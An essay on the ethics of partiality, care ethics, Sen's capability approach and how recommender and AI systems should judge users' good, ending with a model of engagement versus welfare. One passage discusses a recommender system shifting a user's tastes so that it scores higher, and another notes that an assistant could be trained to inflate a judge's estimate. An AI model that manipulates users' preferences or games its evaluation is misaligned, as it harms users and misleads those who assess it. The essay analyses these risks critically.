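Williams's argument might suggest that the man should save his wife because his own life would lose its meaning without her, which seems to be the wrong reason. *Reasons of Love and Moral Thinking* distinguishes three rival accounts of such reasons, which base them on a person's projects, the relationship or the individual who is loved.

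Samuel Scheffler defends the second account in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*. He argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a source of reasons. If Ann values her friendship with Bob this way, his illness gives her a reason to visit that she wouldn't have if they had never met. Someone who claimed to value a friendship but saw no such reasons would not really value it. So these reasons exist unless everyone who values a friendship for its own sake is mistaken. They also differ from reasons that come from projects. Ann can abandon a novel she is writing without wronging anybody, but if she abandons Bob, he has grounds for complaint.

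Niko Kolodny applies a similar idea to love. People usually fall in love for reasons such as wit or kindness, but they don't leave as soon as someone wittier comes along. In *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, Wong calls these two facts love's selectivity and constancy, and argues that neither the loved person's qualities nor the bare fact of who they are explains both. On Kolodny's account, love is a way of valuing a relationship with a particular history. If Ann loves Bob, an exact double of him would have all his charm but not their shared history, such as the time he sat with her through her divorce.

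Critics also find this account slightly wrong, because when Ann visits Bob in hospital, she goes for his sake and not for the friendship's. *Reasons of Love and Moral Thinking* therefore builds on the third account, in which her reason is Bob's value as an individual. But every other patient on the ward is also an individual, with equal moral worth. The account still needs to explain why Bob's value gives Ann more reason to visit him than it gives a passer-by, and Ann and Bob's shared history is the obvious explanation.

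Scheffler also discusses an objection about fairness. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each have ten hours a month to help others and divide them equally between the other two, so that everyone receives ten. Ann and Bob then become close friends and give each other eight hours, leaving two each for Cara. If Cara still divides her time equally, Ann and Bob now receive 13 hours each and she receives four. Ann and Bob already had the benefit of the friendship, and its duties have made Cara worse off. A defender of partiality can reply that friends' duties don't cancel what they owe to others, but then has to say how many hours Cara can demand, and neither Scheffler nor Kolodny offers a formula for that.

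### From Gilligan to Tronto

Care ethicists start with the fact that everyone depends on others to feed and protect them early in life, and that most people need similar help again when they are ill or old. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, care ethics became a distinct moral theory in the mid-1980s, mainly through the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings.

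Gilligan objected to a scale of moral development devised by her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked children whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that would save his dying wife if he can't afford to buy it. Jake, aged eleven, says yes, because a life is worth more than money, and calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy, also eleven, worries that Heinz might go to jail and leave his wife with nobody to look after her, and thinks he should talk the problem over with the druggist. Kohlberg's scale placed Amy below Jake, but Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how these people could keep responding to one another's needs.

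Gilligan associated this "different voice" with women, a claim that has held up poorly, though the philosophical question doesn't depend on who reasons like Amy. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde's 2000 meta-analysis of 113 studies found only small differences between the sexes. The political scientist Joan Tronto had argued in her 1987 article *Beyond Gender Difference* that defenders of care should stop presenting it as women's morality. If people in subordinate positions reason more about care, their position may explain this better than their sex does.

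In Noddings's account of care, the carer first becomes absorbed in how things are for the other person, then puts her energy into that person's aims. Thompson Rivers University's *Feminist Ethics* gives the example of a parent with a crying baby, who shares the baby's feeling that something is wrong and comforts it before trying to work out the cause. For Noddings, care is complete only when the other person receives it and responds in some way, as when the baby settles.

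Virginia Held morally evaluates relationships themselves. A marriage can be bad because one spouse never listens, even if neither breaks a rule. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, lists seven values that Held uses to judge relations: attentiveness, empathy, mutual concern, sensitivity, responsiveness, taking responsibility and trustworthiness. Randall thinks that Held doesn't adequately justify the list and that it leaves out competence and respect. Omitting competence is serious, since a devoted son who mixes up his father's pills may have all seven of Held's qualities.

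Tronto includes competence in her account of care. She and Berenice Fisher defined care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" the world around them so that they can live well in it. This includes brain surgery and laundry. *The Deeply Political Act of Caring* (Tronto, 2016) divides care into four phases and connects each to a virtue that people develop by practising it. An example in *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) shows how the phases work. A frail woman with osteoporosis refuses to enter assisted living because the available homes don't allow dogs.

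| Phase | Virtue | The woman with the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | Her daughter sees that she needs the dog's company as well as help at home |
| Caring for: accepting that one must act | Responsibility | The daughter, or a public agency, undertakes to arrange help |
| Caregiving: doing the work | Competence | An aide knows how to lift someone with brittle bones |
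| Care-receiving: finding out whether it worked | Responsiveness | Someone asks her how things are going, and changes them if necessary |

Different people may handle different phases, and things can go wrong between one phase and the next. A manager who has never met the woman may allow the aide twenty minutes a visit, which is too little. The last phase often reveals a new need, and the process starts again. In her 2013 book *Caring Democracy*, Tronto added a fifth phase, caring with, in which citizens share the work of care in ways consistent with justice and equality.

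### What a total leaves out

A utilitarian can count nearly everything in the table as a cause of welfare. If the dog makes the woman happy, her happiness goes into the sum. Care ethicists and defenders of partiality need cases in which total welfare is the same but something still seems to be missing.

Imagine two newborn babies in hospital, each with a father who has an hour to spare. Each father can hold his own child or the other man's, and the babies are too young to know the difference. Both arrangements comfort the babies equally, so if nothing else changes, total welfare is the same. Yet if the fathers chose to hold each other's babies, that would need some explanation. In real life, as a utilitarian would point out, the hour would strengthen the bond between father and child, which does good later. But many parents would think the father has a reason to hold his own child today even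 if it had no such effect.

History matters in a similar way. Suppose a friend who nursed you through a long illness now needs nursing, and so does a stranger who would benefit exactly as much. But you owe something only to your friend. Dependence is easier for a utilitarian to handle. A baby with nobody else to feed it loses more from your absence than a friend with ten other visitors. The sum of benefits includes that difference but leaves out who has accepted responsibility for the baby, which is a fact about the past.

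Tronto's fourth phase concerns who has the authority to say whether care is good. She is wary of satisfaction surveys because they treat patients as well-informed consumers, which sick people often aren't. One survey of nursing also excluded relatives who might have noticed more than the patient did. She also rejects leaving the judgement to professionals, who have agendas of their own. She wants institutions to provide occasions for patients, relatives and staff to argue about what someone needs, and to revise the answer as needs change, so a score collected beforehand can't settle the question.

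Bennett argues that an act can be caring even if the person cared for doesn't recognise it as such. He attributes the opposite view to Tronto, Noddings and Eva Feder Kittay. His position fits ordinary cases, such as a nurse turning an unconscious patient to prevent bedsores. Tronto herself grants that a baby or a patient in a coma won't say thank you, and says that care is complete when it meets the need. The recipient's view then works best as evidence of whether the need has been met, and carers should seek it whenever the recipient can give it.

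### Godwin's fire and Singer's pond

The political philosopher William Godwin thought that family ties should carry no weight of their own. In *Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a fire from which you can save either a chambermaid or Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book of immense value to humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* notes that the chambermaid is your mother. Godwin said you should still save Fénelon, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my".

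Defenders of partiality can reply that the word "my" has no moral force of its own and merely points to a relation. "My debt" contains the same word, and most people think I should repay a debt even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Godwin would have rejected this too, since he thought even promises should give way to the general good. His case is harder to dismiss when saving your mother means letting a hundred people die. Many who believe in special duties to parents think the hundred should then come first. They need to explain how much extra weight a mother gets, and "because she is my mother" doesn't explain that.

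Godwin's contemporaries were less patient with him, and in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801) he complained of a "flood of ribaldry, invective and intolerance" against him and his writings. By then he had softened his views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)* reports that he came to count inattention to feeling and private affections among the errors of the first edition.

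Peter Singer's 1972 argument begins with a duty that almost everybody accepts. If you pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you should wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer sees no moral difference between that child and one dying of hunger thousands of miles away whom you could save at a similar cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* treats this as a classic move from a particular obligation, to rescue the child in front of you, to a general one, to rescue every dying child you can.

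This argument is about distance, so it counts against limiting duties to people one can meet, but not directly against saving your mother first. Noddings wrote in 1984 that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because they could not complete the relation by responding to her unless she abandoned people to whom she already had obligations. This is a poor reason to do nothing, since food helps a hungry child whether or not the donor hears about it. Noddings later gave more importance to caring about distant people, and Weil's example avoids the problem because the Grail goes to a passing stranger.

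*What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020) recounts that Singer gives 40% of his income to effective charities, but spent more on his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease than his own arguments allowed. He remarked that "it is different when it's your mother". His spending doesn't refute his arguments, since people often fall short of correct principles. A defender of partiality would say that he was responding to a reason his theory omits.

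### Who receives care and who provides it

Tronto warns that care is always at risk of parochialism, in which carers come to prefer people close to them. If everyone cares only for those close to them, people with rich and healthy relatives get excellent care and orphans get little. Closer attention to individuals doesn't solve this, because a mother can see her son clearly and still never think about the child next door.

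Caring is also work, and Tronto points out that societies assign it along lines of class, caste, gender and race, and pay badly for it. A theory that praises devotion can make this worse. If a daughter gives up her job to nurse her father, praising her attentiveness does nothing to make her brother help. Gilligan saw this danger and described moral maturity as including oneself among the people one cares for. Tronto wants society to leave carers room for a life outside care.

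Her remedies are political, including decent pay for carers and a say for everyone involved in how to share the work. But the brother and sister's attention to their father doesn't settle who should nurse him. They need some principle of fairness, and so do officials who divide a limited budget among thousands of families. Held accepted that care ethics needs a place for justice. It is harder to say whether an impartial theory could supply that justice and also leave room for love.

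### Railton's devoted consequentialist

Consequentialists judge acts by how good their outcomes are, and utilitarians are the best-known kind. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a consequentialist can love people as wholeheartedly as anyone. He contrasts two husbands, John and Juan. John says he looks after Anne because he knows her needs better than anyone else and so is well placed to help. Anne might reasonably be hurt by this explanation. Juan says he loves Linda, and adds only when pressed that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs.

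Railton separates what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. The right act is the one with the best outcome, but someone who always tries to calculate it may do worse than someone with strong attachments, much as a tennis player who thinks constantly about winning may play badly. His "sophisticated consequentialist" therefore acts from love most of the time, but would seek to live differently if he came to believe his way of life was not morally defensible.

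Juan and his wife, Linda, live apart, and one week she sounds depressed. He could pay for an extra trip to see her, or give the money to a charity that would use it to dig a well. Suppose the trip would produce 10 units of welfare and the well 25. Suppose also that Juan's devotion to Linda produces 300 units a year. If he instead redirected his money whenever a well would produce more welfare than a trip, the marriage would deteriorate and the wells would produce 200 units a year. Juan should then remain the kind of husband who takes the trip, even though taking it is the wrong act, a result Railton accepts.

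Juan still goes because Linda is unhappy. But under Railton's theory, he should become less attached to her if the wells would produce 500 units a year. Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley argued in 1995 that someone whose attachment depends on that condition is not a true friend. Woodcock (2009), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, gives the standard objection that a consequentialist friend will leave you as soon as she can do more good without you.

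Railton can respond that every decent person's love has limits, and that Linda shouldn't want a husband who would commit murder for her. She may still care what the limits are. Most people's idea of love allows for a husband who would leave rather than do something terrible, but not for one who would leave because a charity had become more efficient. Juan may never leave, because in practice he can't switch his affections on and off, but his theory gives Linda no better assurance than that.

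### Goodin's division of responsibility

Robert Goodin proposed in 1988 that many special responsibilities, including those of states to their citizens, are ways of dividing up general duties. For example, everyone at a beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if the whole crowd plunges in, people will get in one another's way. It works better to appoint a lifeguard, whose special duty to the swimmers comes from the general duty everyone has. The same reasoning extends to parents, because children do better when one or two adults know them well than when each adult gives every child in town a few minutes a year.

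Goodin has a better answer to parochialism than Noddings does. If the lifeguard faints, the duty returns to everybody on the beach. Likewise, when a child has no parents or a refugee has no state, the general duty remains and others have to take it up. This fits Tronto's second phase, in which somebody has to accept responsibility before any work gets done.

The problem with a pure division of labour is that it makes the people in these roles replaceable. If another lifeguard swims slightly faster, the beach should hire her instead. If a neighbour would raise your daughter slightly better than you do, the same reasoning favours reassigning the child. Goodin could answer that moving children does harm, and that parents work harder when nobody can replace them. Those are good reasons for leaving families alone, but a mother may feel that they miss why the child is hers to raise. In *Moral Partiality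 and Duties of Love*, Brogaard (2023) defends special duties to people we love that don't derive from impartial ones.

### Counting friendship in the sum

Perhaps the sum should include relationships. Hurka's *Value and Friendship* describes how the philosopher G. E. Moore counted personal affection among the greatest goods, alongside the contemplation of beauty. Moore thought that people should promote friendship as they promote any other good. On this view, a world with more friendship is better even if nobody in it feels more pleasure. Including friendship therefore fixes one fault in a total that counts only pleasure and pain.

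T. M. Scanlon replied that someone who values friendship sees reasons first to be a good friend, and only second to promote friendship in general. We wouldn't admire how much a man valued friendship if he betrayed one friend to make several new ones. Moore's defenders can count the betrayal as a great evil. If a betrayal counts for −50 and a new friendship for 10, the man would need more than five new friends to justify it. But some number would still be enough, as it was with headaches and deaths. Moore's defenders would also have to approve of one betrayal that prevented two similar betrayals by other people.

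Another fix is to let each person give extra weight to their own relationships. Ann might count Bob's welfare three times and a stranger's once. This protects Bob, but everyone no longer shares a single total, because Ann and a stranger will rank some outcomes differently.

Partiality can also defeat its own purpose, as Parfit showed with cases about parents. Suppose Ann can give either 3 units of welfare to her own child or 5 to Bob's, and Bob has the same choice in reverse. Both children get 3 if each parent favours their own, but 5 if each helps the other's. Parents who can talk to each other should agree to help each other's children, and their concern for their own children gives them a reason to. When thousands of parents face such a choice and can't make binding agreements, they need either a more impartial outlook or an institution that enforces the exchange.

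### Do people trust impartial helpers?

Williams assumed that a wife would want her husband to be partial to her. For years, psychologists who studied utilitarian judgement mostly asked people about sacrificing one person to save several. In *Impartial Beneficence*, Everett objects that such dilemmas ignore utilitarians' equal concern for strangers. He has also helped to run experiments on how people see those who show this concern.

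Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, ran four online studies with 2,086 participants in total. In the first, participants read about a woman who had to choose between helping a relative and helping a larger number of strangers. In one scenario, she could spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding flooded houses. In another, she could spend $2,000 on fixing her grandson's car or on mosquito nets. In the other three studies, participants rated someone who had said what a woman in such a position should do, or who had judged a dilemma about killing. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the choice between relatives and strangers, with the rating of the person who favored the relative first.

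| Study | As a friend | As a spouse | As a boss | As a political leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.10, 5.05 | 6.09, 4.90 | 5.33, 5.33 | 4.53, 5.13 |
| 2 | 5.39, 4.78 | 5.25, 4.55 | 4.75, 4.70 | 4.08, 4.46 |
| 3 | 5.39, 4.88 | 5.34, 4.55 | 5.02, 4.66 | 4.50, 4.51 |
| 4 | 5.38, 4.54 | 5.28, 4.31 | 4.86, 4.68 | 4.16, 4.43 |

Participants consistently expected the impartial person to make a worse friend and spouse. They preferred her as a political leader in the first two studies and had no clear preference in the last two. They rated her as less moral only in the fourth study.

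Participants trusted partial and impartial partners equally with money. In the second study, they could send a partner up to 30 cents, which the experimenters doubled and the partner could then share. They sent about 18.5 cents to both kinds of partner. In the third study, 71% cooperated with a partial partner and 72% with an impartial one. Everett and colleagues point out that the players were anonymous strangers, to whom the partner had no special duty.

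Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, did find less trust in impartial partners, using a dilemma close to Godwin's. A Chinese firefighter can save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work could save many lives, and participants learned which one their partner would have him save. In a trust game with 399 people, participants could invest up to ten tokens in their partner. They invested an average of 6.14 if the partner chose the mother and 4.39 if the partner chose the negotiator. Both groups had invested similar amounts before hearing the partner's view. Participants also rated the impartial partner as much less warm (3.76 versus 5.50 out of 7) but about equally competent.

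In a third experiment with 449 people, the gap in trust was similar, 6.57 to 5.27, and came from participants who had little sympathy for impartial ethics. The gap was smaller in the first experiment, where 530 people played a four-person investment game, at 55.75 tokens to 51.45 out of 100. Letting one's mother burn is far more serious than leaving a grandson's car unrepaired, which could explain why these players withheld trust when Everett's did not. But the two teams also used different countries and different payments, so it is hard to be sure of the reason.

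Neither set of results shows that Godwin was wrong, since people may distrust someone who is right. Railton could even cite them to support his view, because a consequentialist whom nobody wants as a friend will probably do less good.

McManus and colleagues studied how relationships affect the moral credit people get for helping. In their first study, 209 Americans read stories about people helping others. In one, John helps a new neighbour move furniture. When only one person needed help, participants rated his moral goodness 6.27 out of 7 if she was a stranger and 6.07 if she was a cousin he hadn't seen for years. When both were moving in and he could help only one, they rated him 4.91 for choosing the stranger and 5.35 for choosing the cousin. A second study found the same reversal. Because John and his cousin had almost no recent contact, participants seem to have thought that kinship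 creates some obligation by itself. This is some evidence against Kolodny's idea that shared history creates such obligations, though the gap was less than half a point.

Their last study gave the helper a job that requires impartiality. *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals* describes an example in which two students, one of them a distant relative of the professor, each ask the professor for an inconvenient off-campus meeting about graduate school. Participants thought better of the professor for helping the stranger. Goodin could easily explain this, because a professor's assigned responsibility is to all the students. Participants apparently want a neighbour to favour relatives but want a professor to be impartial, so a single rule about how much extra weight relatives deserve would get one of the two cases wrong.

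## The case for judging freedoms and considered values

Utilitarians and their critics mostly disagree about how to combine the good of different people. Amartya Sen, whose objections to Harsanyi came up earlier, also disputes what they count as a person's good. He thinks neither happiness nor preference satisfaction measures how well someone is doing, so adding up either can mislead, whatever the weights.

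### What people can do and be

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor people, A and B. A has more money and eats more, but a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease leave A more undernourished than B. Sen denies that A has the higher standard of living, because he judges it by the life a person manages to lead with the food.

Sen calls the things a person manages to do or be functionings, such as being well nourished or, in Adam Smith's example, appearing in public without shame. A person's capabilities are the functionings they could achieve if they chose to. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

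Rights and possessions don't guarantee capabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the legal right to vote, but the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Capabilities also have to be available together. A poor single parent may be able to take a job or to look after her children properly, but not both.

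Sen considers pleasure, desire and choice as competing interpretations of utility. He agrees that happiness matters, but thinks other things matter too. If propaganda has taught someone poor, ill and overworked to be content, that person still isn't doing well. Choices are also a poor measure of how much a person benefits, since people choose things for the glory of a football team or the sake of a great-aunt. Like Hausman, Sen accepts desires and choices as evidence, though he treats them as evidence of what people value. But he thinks this evidence is biased against people with few prospects.

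### Learning to want less

People who expect disappointment often stop wanting what they can't have, which Sen describes as "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Suppose a city can improve the buses in one of two equally large districts. In the first, buses come every ten minutes, and residents who want them every five rate the service 5 out of 10. In the second, one bus comes a day, and residents who never expected more rate it 7. Better buses would raise the first rating by 3 points and the second by only 1, because people in the second district have stopped making plans that need a bus. If the city maximizes total satisfaction, it will spend the money in the first district. Giving priority to the worse off strengthens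 the case for the first district, since its rating is lower. Passenger numbers don't correct the problem, because few people can use a bus that comes once a day.

It is hard to say how common such adaptation is. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, reports Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced who stayed in full-time education at sixteen, among those who had the option. David Clark, reviewing evidence from poorer countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Serene Khader warns that outsiders also mistake constraints for preferences. For example, a mother who doesn't apply for jobs may want one but have no childcare.

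### Preferences and scrutinised values

Sen asks what a person would value "on serious and fearless reflection", rather than taking their desires as given. A smoker can want a cigarette without valuing smoking. Values, unlike cravings, are also open to challenge, since we can ask someone why they value a thing and they may change their mind. Sen therefore speaks of the lives people "have reason to value".

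The American philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks citizens should do much of this scrutiny together. He asked his students about Mineral King, a Californian valley where Disney planned a ski resort. Few wanted to visit the wilderness and many more would have visited the resort, but nearly all thought building it would be wrong. Their preferences as consumers conflicted with their views as citizens. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* summarises Sagoff's view that environmental decisions should be made through open debate about the public interest, and that no specifiable method can determine what such debates should conclude.

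An economist could ask what the students would pay to keep the valley wild and include that in the total. Sagoff rejects this because the students were making a judgement about what the country should do. A payment of $20 reflects how strongly a student feels, or how much money she has, but not whether she is right. In *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public-Goods*, Sagoff (1998) contrasts an approach based on principles with the utilitarian one based on preferences.

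Confident speakers can dominate deliberation, and a group that still disagrees at the end has to vote. In *Comparing group deliberation to other forms of preference aggregation*, Murphy, Mavrommati and colleagues (2017) had groups discuss the value of what ecosystems provide. Most participants were satisfied with the outcome, especially those who felt that others had listened and that they had influenced the result. This counts in favour of deliberation, but people can feel heard in a group that reaches a poor valuation.

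### When a system shapes what people want

Poverty changes people's preferences without anyone planning it, but a recommender can change them in whichever direction raises its score. Suppose a platform could gradually switch Ann, the documentary lover from earlier, to short clips. The table shows her satisfaction out of 10.

| Tastes used for scoring | Keep documentaries | Switch her to clips |
|---|---|---|
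| Those she has now | 8 | 3 |
| Those she would have after switching | 4 | 9 |
| Those she has when she watches | 8 | 9 |

Ann's earlier tastes favour documentaries and her later tastes favour clips. If engineers score the system by how satisfied she is when she watches, it scores higher by changing her tastes. Using her earlier tastes instead would remove that incentive. But if the clips were opera, the same numbers could represent an education, and a rule that protects Ann from clips would also stop anyone from teaching her to enjoy opera.

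In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a system's goal when it can influence people's preferences. Every definition either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious.

Comparisons over time can go wrong even if tastes stay the same. In one of Sen's examples, someone always prefers bundle II to bundle I but gets less out of everything in the second period. Suppose bundle II gives her 10 units of utility in the first period and 6 in the second, while bundle I gives her 8 and then 4. If she switches from bundle I to bundle II between periods, she gets the bundle she prefers, but her utility falls from 8 to 6. Similarly, a jaded user might prefer this year's feed to last year's and still enjoy it less.

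### Proposals for feeds and assistants

Sgarro and Ramachandran apply Sen's approach to a man scrolling through X. They think he lacks freedom because personalisation keeps narrowing what he sees to what he already responds to. He also can't easily leave, since other people are on the platform and rival services don't connect to it. They would ask what he is able to do there, and whether scrolling crowds out his social life elsewhere. They think the approach best suits online spaces for conversation and learning, because citizens have a say in how they interact with one another, whereas consumers generally don't have such a say over products. Their article offers no measure of these freedoms and no test. *Open, to What End?* (2026) is a little more specific. It judges an open web search system by whether people can critique, copy, adapt and help build it.

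*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal about how AI systems and institutions should represent what people value. It objects that a preference ordering may record that someone put her career before her family, but not whether she did so from ambition or under pressure. An ordering also leaves out people's reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. Written principles can contain reasons but are often too vague. If a student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean supplying them, refusing, or explaining the concepts.

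Edelman and colleagues want what they call thick models of value, which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people hold. Such a model might exclude things people want only as a means, such as wealth. It might also treat a change of values as an improvement only if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. This test would help in Ann's case, because she might be able to explain what she used to overlook in opera but not what she gained by switching to clips. But a persuasive system could also give her an explanation, and Edelman and colleagues list how to tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

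They suggest assistants that ask what a user means by "health" before optimising it. They also propose intermediaries that would negotiate for thousands of users at once and pay AI companies according to how much users' lives improved. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

They do report one trial, of a method called Moral Graph Elicitation that Oliver Klingefjord, one of the paper's authors, developed with colleagues. A chatbot interviewed people about cases such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" later mentioned chances for the girl to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and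 an algorithm combined their judgements into a graph to find the wisest values.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% called the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but it measures acceptance. The method doesn't cover using the winning values to choose ChatGPT's responses, which would be a further step. The graph is also still a form of aggregation, since it combines many people's judgements about which value is wiser.

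### Who draws up the list?

Martha Nussbaum, who did most to develop the approach after Sen, lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. She wants every constitution to guarantee a minimum of each and would leave the details to be decided locally. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) declines to give a fixed list. He thinks the right selection of capabilities depends on its purpose and should come from public discussion.

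If people have learned to want little, however, they may leave important capabilities off a list they draw up themselves. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) adds that critics can call the approach impractical when participants can't agree on a list. Agreement is easier when the list has a narrower purpose. Elizabeth Anderson, for instance, limits political justice to the capabilities people need to take part as equal citizens. For a social media feed, these might include finding reliable news about an election and answering a false accusation. Designers would still need another basis for judging entertainment.

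### Choosing without a total

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a formal way to compare options without adding up capabilities. A person's functionings are

b = f(x; s, c),

where x is the person's resources, s the social conditions, c personal characteristics such as eyesight, and f the way the person uses the resources. The person's freedom, Q, is the set of all the b they could reach. Q* contains only those that meet a minimum for every basic capability. An AI system must never leave someone who had such options with none, so it may not empty Q*.

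Above the minimum, London and Heidari compare options by the person's considered values, which they distinguish from everyday preferences. They score each option on each value separately. One option is better than another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one.

Suppose Ann wants a feed for learning and for keeping up with friends.

| Feed | Learning | Friends | Sum |
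|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| R | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Feed P scores higher than feed Q on both purposes, so it ranks above Q under any weights. P and R remain unranked. Their equal sums mean little, because doubling the scale for friends would put R ahead. If both purposes are basic, a minimum score of 3 on each rules out R.

Critics can reply that setting the minimum at 3 is as contestable as choosing weights, and that a company has to pick some default when no feed beats all the others. But a company that can offer several feeds can let Ann choose. Letting her choose works less well when a feed's design affects everyone, and P is better for Ann but worse for Bob. Then someone has to compare their claims, and the capability approach doesn't settle how. Its supporters may aim for equality, for a minimum for everyone, or for priority to the worse off.

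### Is this paternalism?

Opponents suspect that experts can use the idea of capabilities to overrule people in the name of their freedom. Sen and Nussbaum answer that they want to secure opportunities and leave people to decide how to use them. London and Heidari likewise accept that someone free to take time off may work long hours because the job is fulfilling. A platform could apply the same principle by making its feed easy to leave without forcing anyone to log off.

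The phrase "reason to value" is harder to defend. If it means whatever people value after reflection, their adapted preferences may survive that reflection, but if it means what is really valuable, experts can overrule them. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that even Sen's procedure of reflective scrutiny depends on assumptions about what is good. This seems right, since anyone designing the procedure has to decide which influences distort people's judgement. But a company that maximises viewing time also makes assumptions about what is good for users, and gives them less chance to dispute those assumptions. Khader proposes discussing suspected adaptation with the people concerned and looking for a strategy together. That is less paternalistic than deciding for them, though it is slow and hard to do with millions of users.

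### Turning capabilities into a test

Researchers have made capabilities measurable in at least one setting. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tests whether people could act on the advice of 15 AI models. Its 400 fictional requests for help are based on human rights reports and come from people whose circumstances rule out the obvious solutions. In one, a travel ban prevents a doctoral student in the United States from attending her father's burial. A model that overlooks the ban may tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

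Another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored the responses from 1 to 5. Every model tested scored lower on whether the person could follow its advice than on whether it had understood the situation, by an average of 24%. The gap was only 5% for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.17 on whether the person could follow its advice and 4.41 on understanding. No model averaged above 3.1 for the safety of its advice.

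The two scales may not be equally demanding, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The AI judge was also one of the models tested, though it agreed well with people from the regions concerned on a sample of responses. The low safety scores don't depend on comparing the scales, and they suggest that sympathetic, well-informed advice can still be dangerous to follow. But no real person tried to follow the advice, so the benchmark measures the judge's estimate of what people could do.

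A company could train an assistant to raise that estimate, which would make the estimate a proxy open to the same Goodhart effects as minutes watched. London and Heidari don't currently intend their criteria to be used for automated compliance, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries. They wrote the model to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary while people are still deciding what to build.

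## Does time spent show what is good for users?

A company may lengthen visits to its platform because it believes that longer visits mean happier users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model in which that belief can be wrong even if the company wants only its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may want more, or may have kept eating without thinking and now hope that the host moves the bowl.

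### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues take the reflective self's preferences to be the user's real ones, so "utility" here means how well a visit serves that self. Four numbers describe a feed and its user:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
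- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the span of real interest, meaning the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the pull, meaning the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one.

A visit has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user watches 1 + q + q² + ... items on average, which adds up to 1/(1−q), and each is worth v − W. Once that interest runs out, the user can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. Until then the user watches p + p² + ... further items, or p/(1−p) on average. These add nothing and each costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. So:

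expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't if the expected utility is negative. The table gives results for v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Stronger pull | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
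| Strongest pull the user accepts | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Longer interest and stronger pull each double the session from 5 items to 10. Longer interest also doubles the user's utility, while stronger pull halves it. A company that records only session length sees the same improvement in both cases.

If engineers keep increasing the pull, sessions lengthen until p reaches 10/11, when the user watches 15 items and gets no net benefit from them. With any more pull, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform varies only pull, the longest sessions give the user exactly zero utility. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then vanish, much as it does when a heavy user suddenly deletes an account.

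Pull isn't always bad, because more gripping videos may also be better. Suppose an item with pull p is worth 3 + 0.8p. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6 and utility rises from 10 to 11. Beyond 0.5, utility falls while sessions keep lengthening, to nearly 19 items. Engineers who stopped at 0.5 would have served the user well, but they couldn't identify that point from session lengths.

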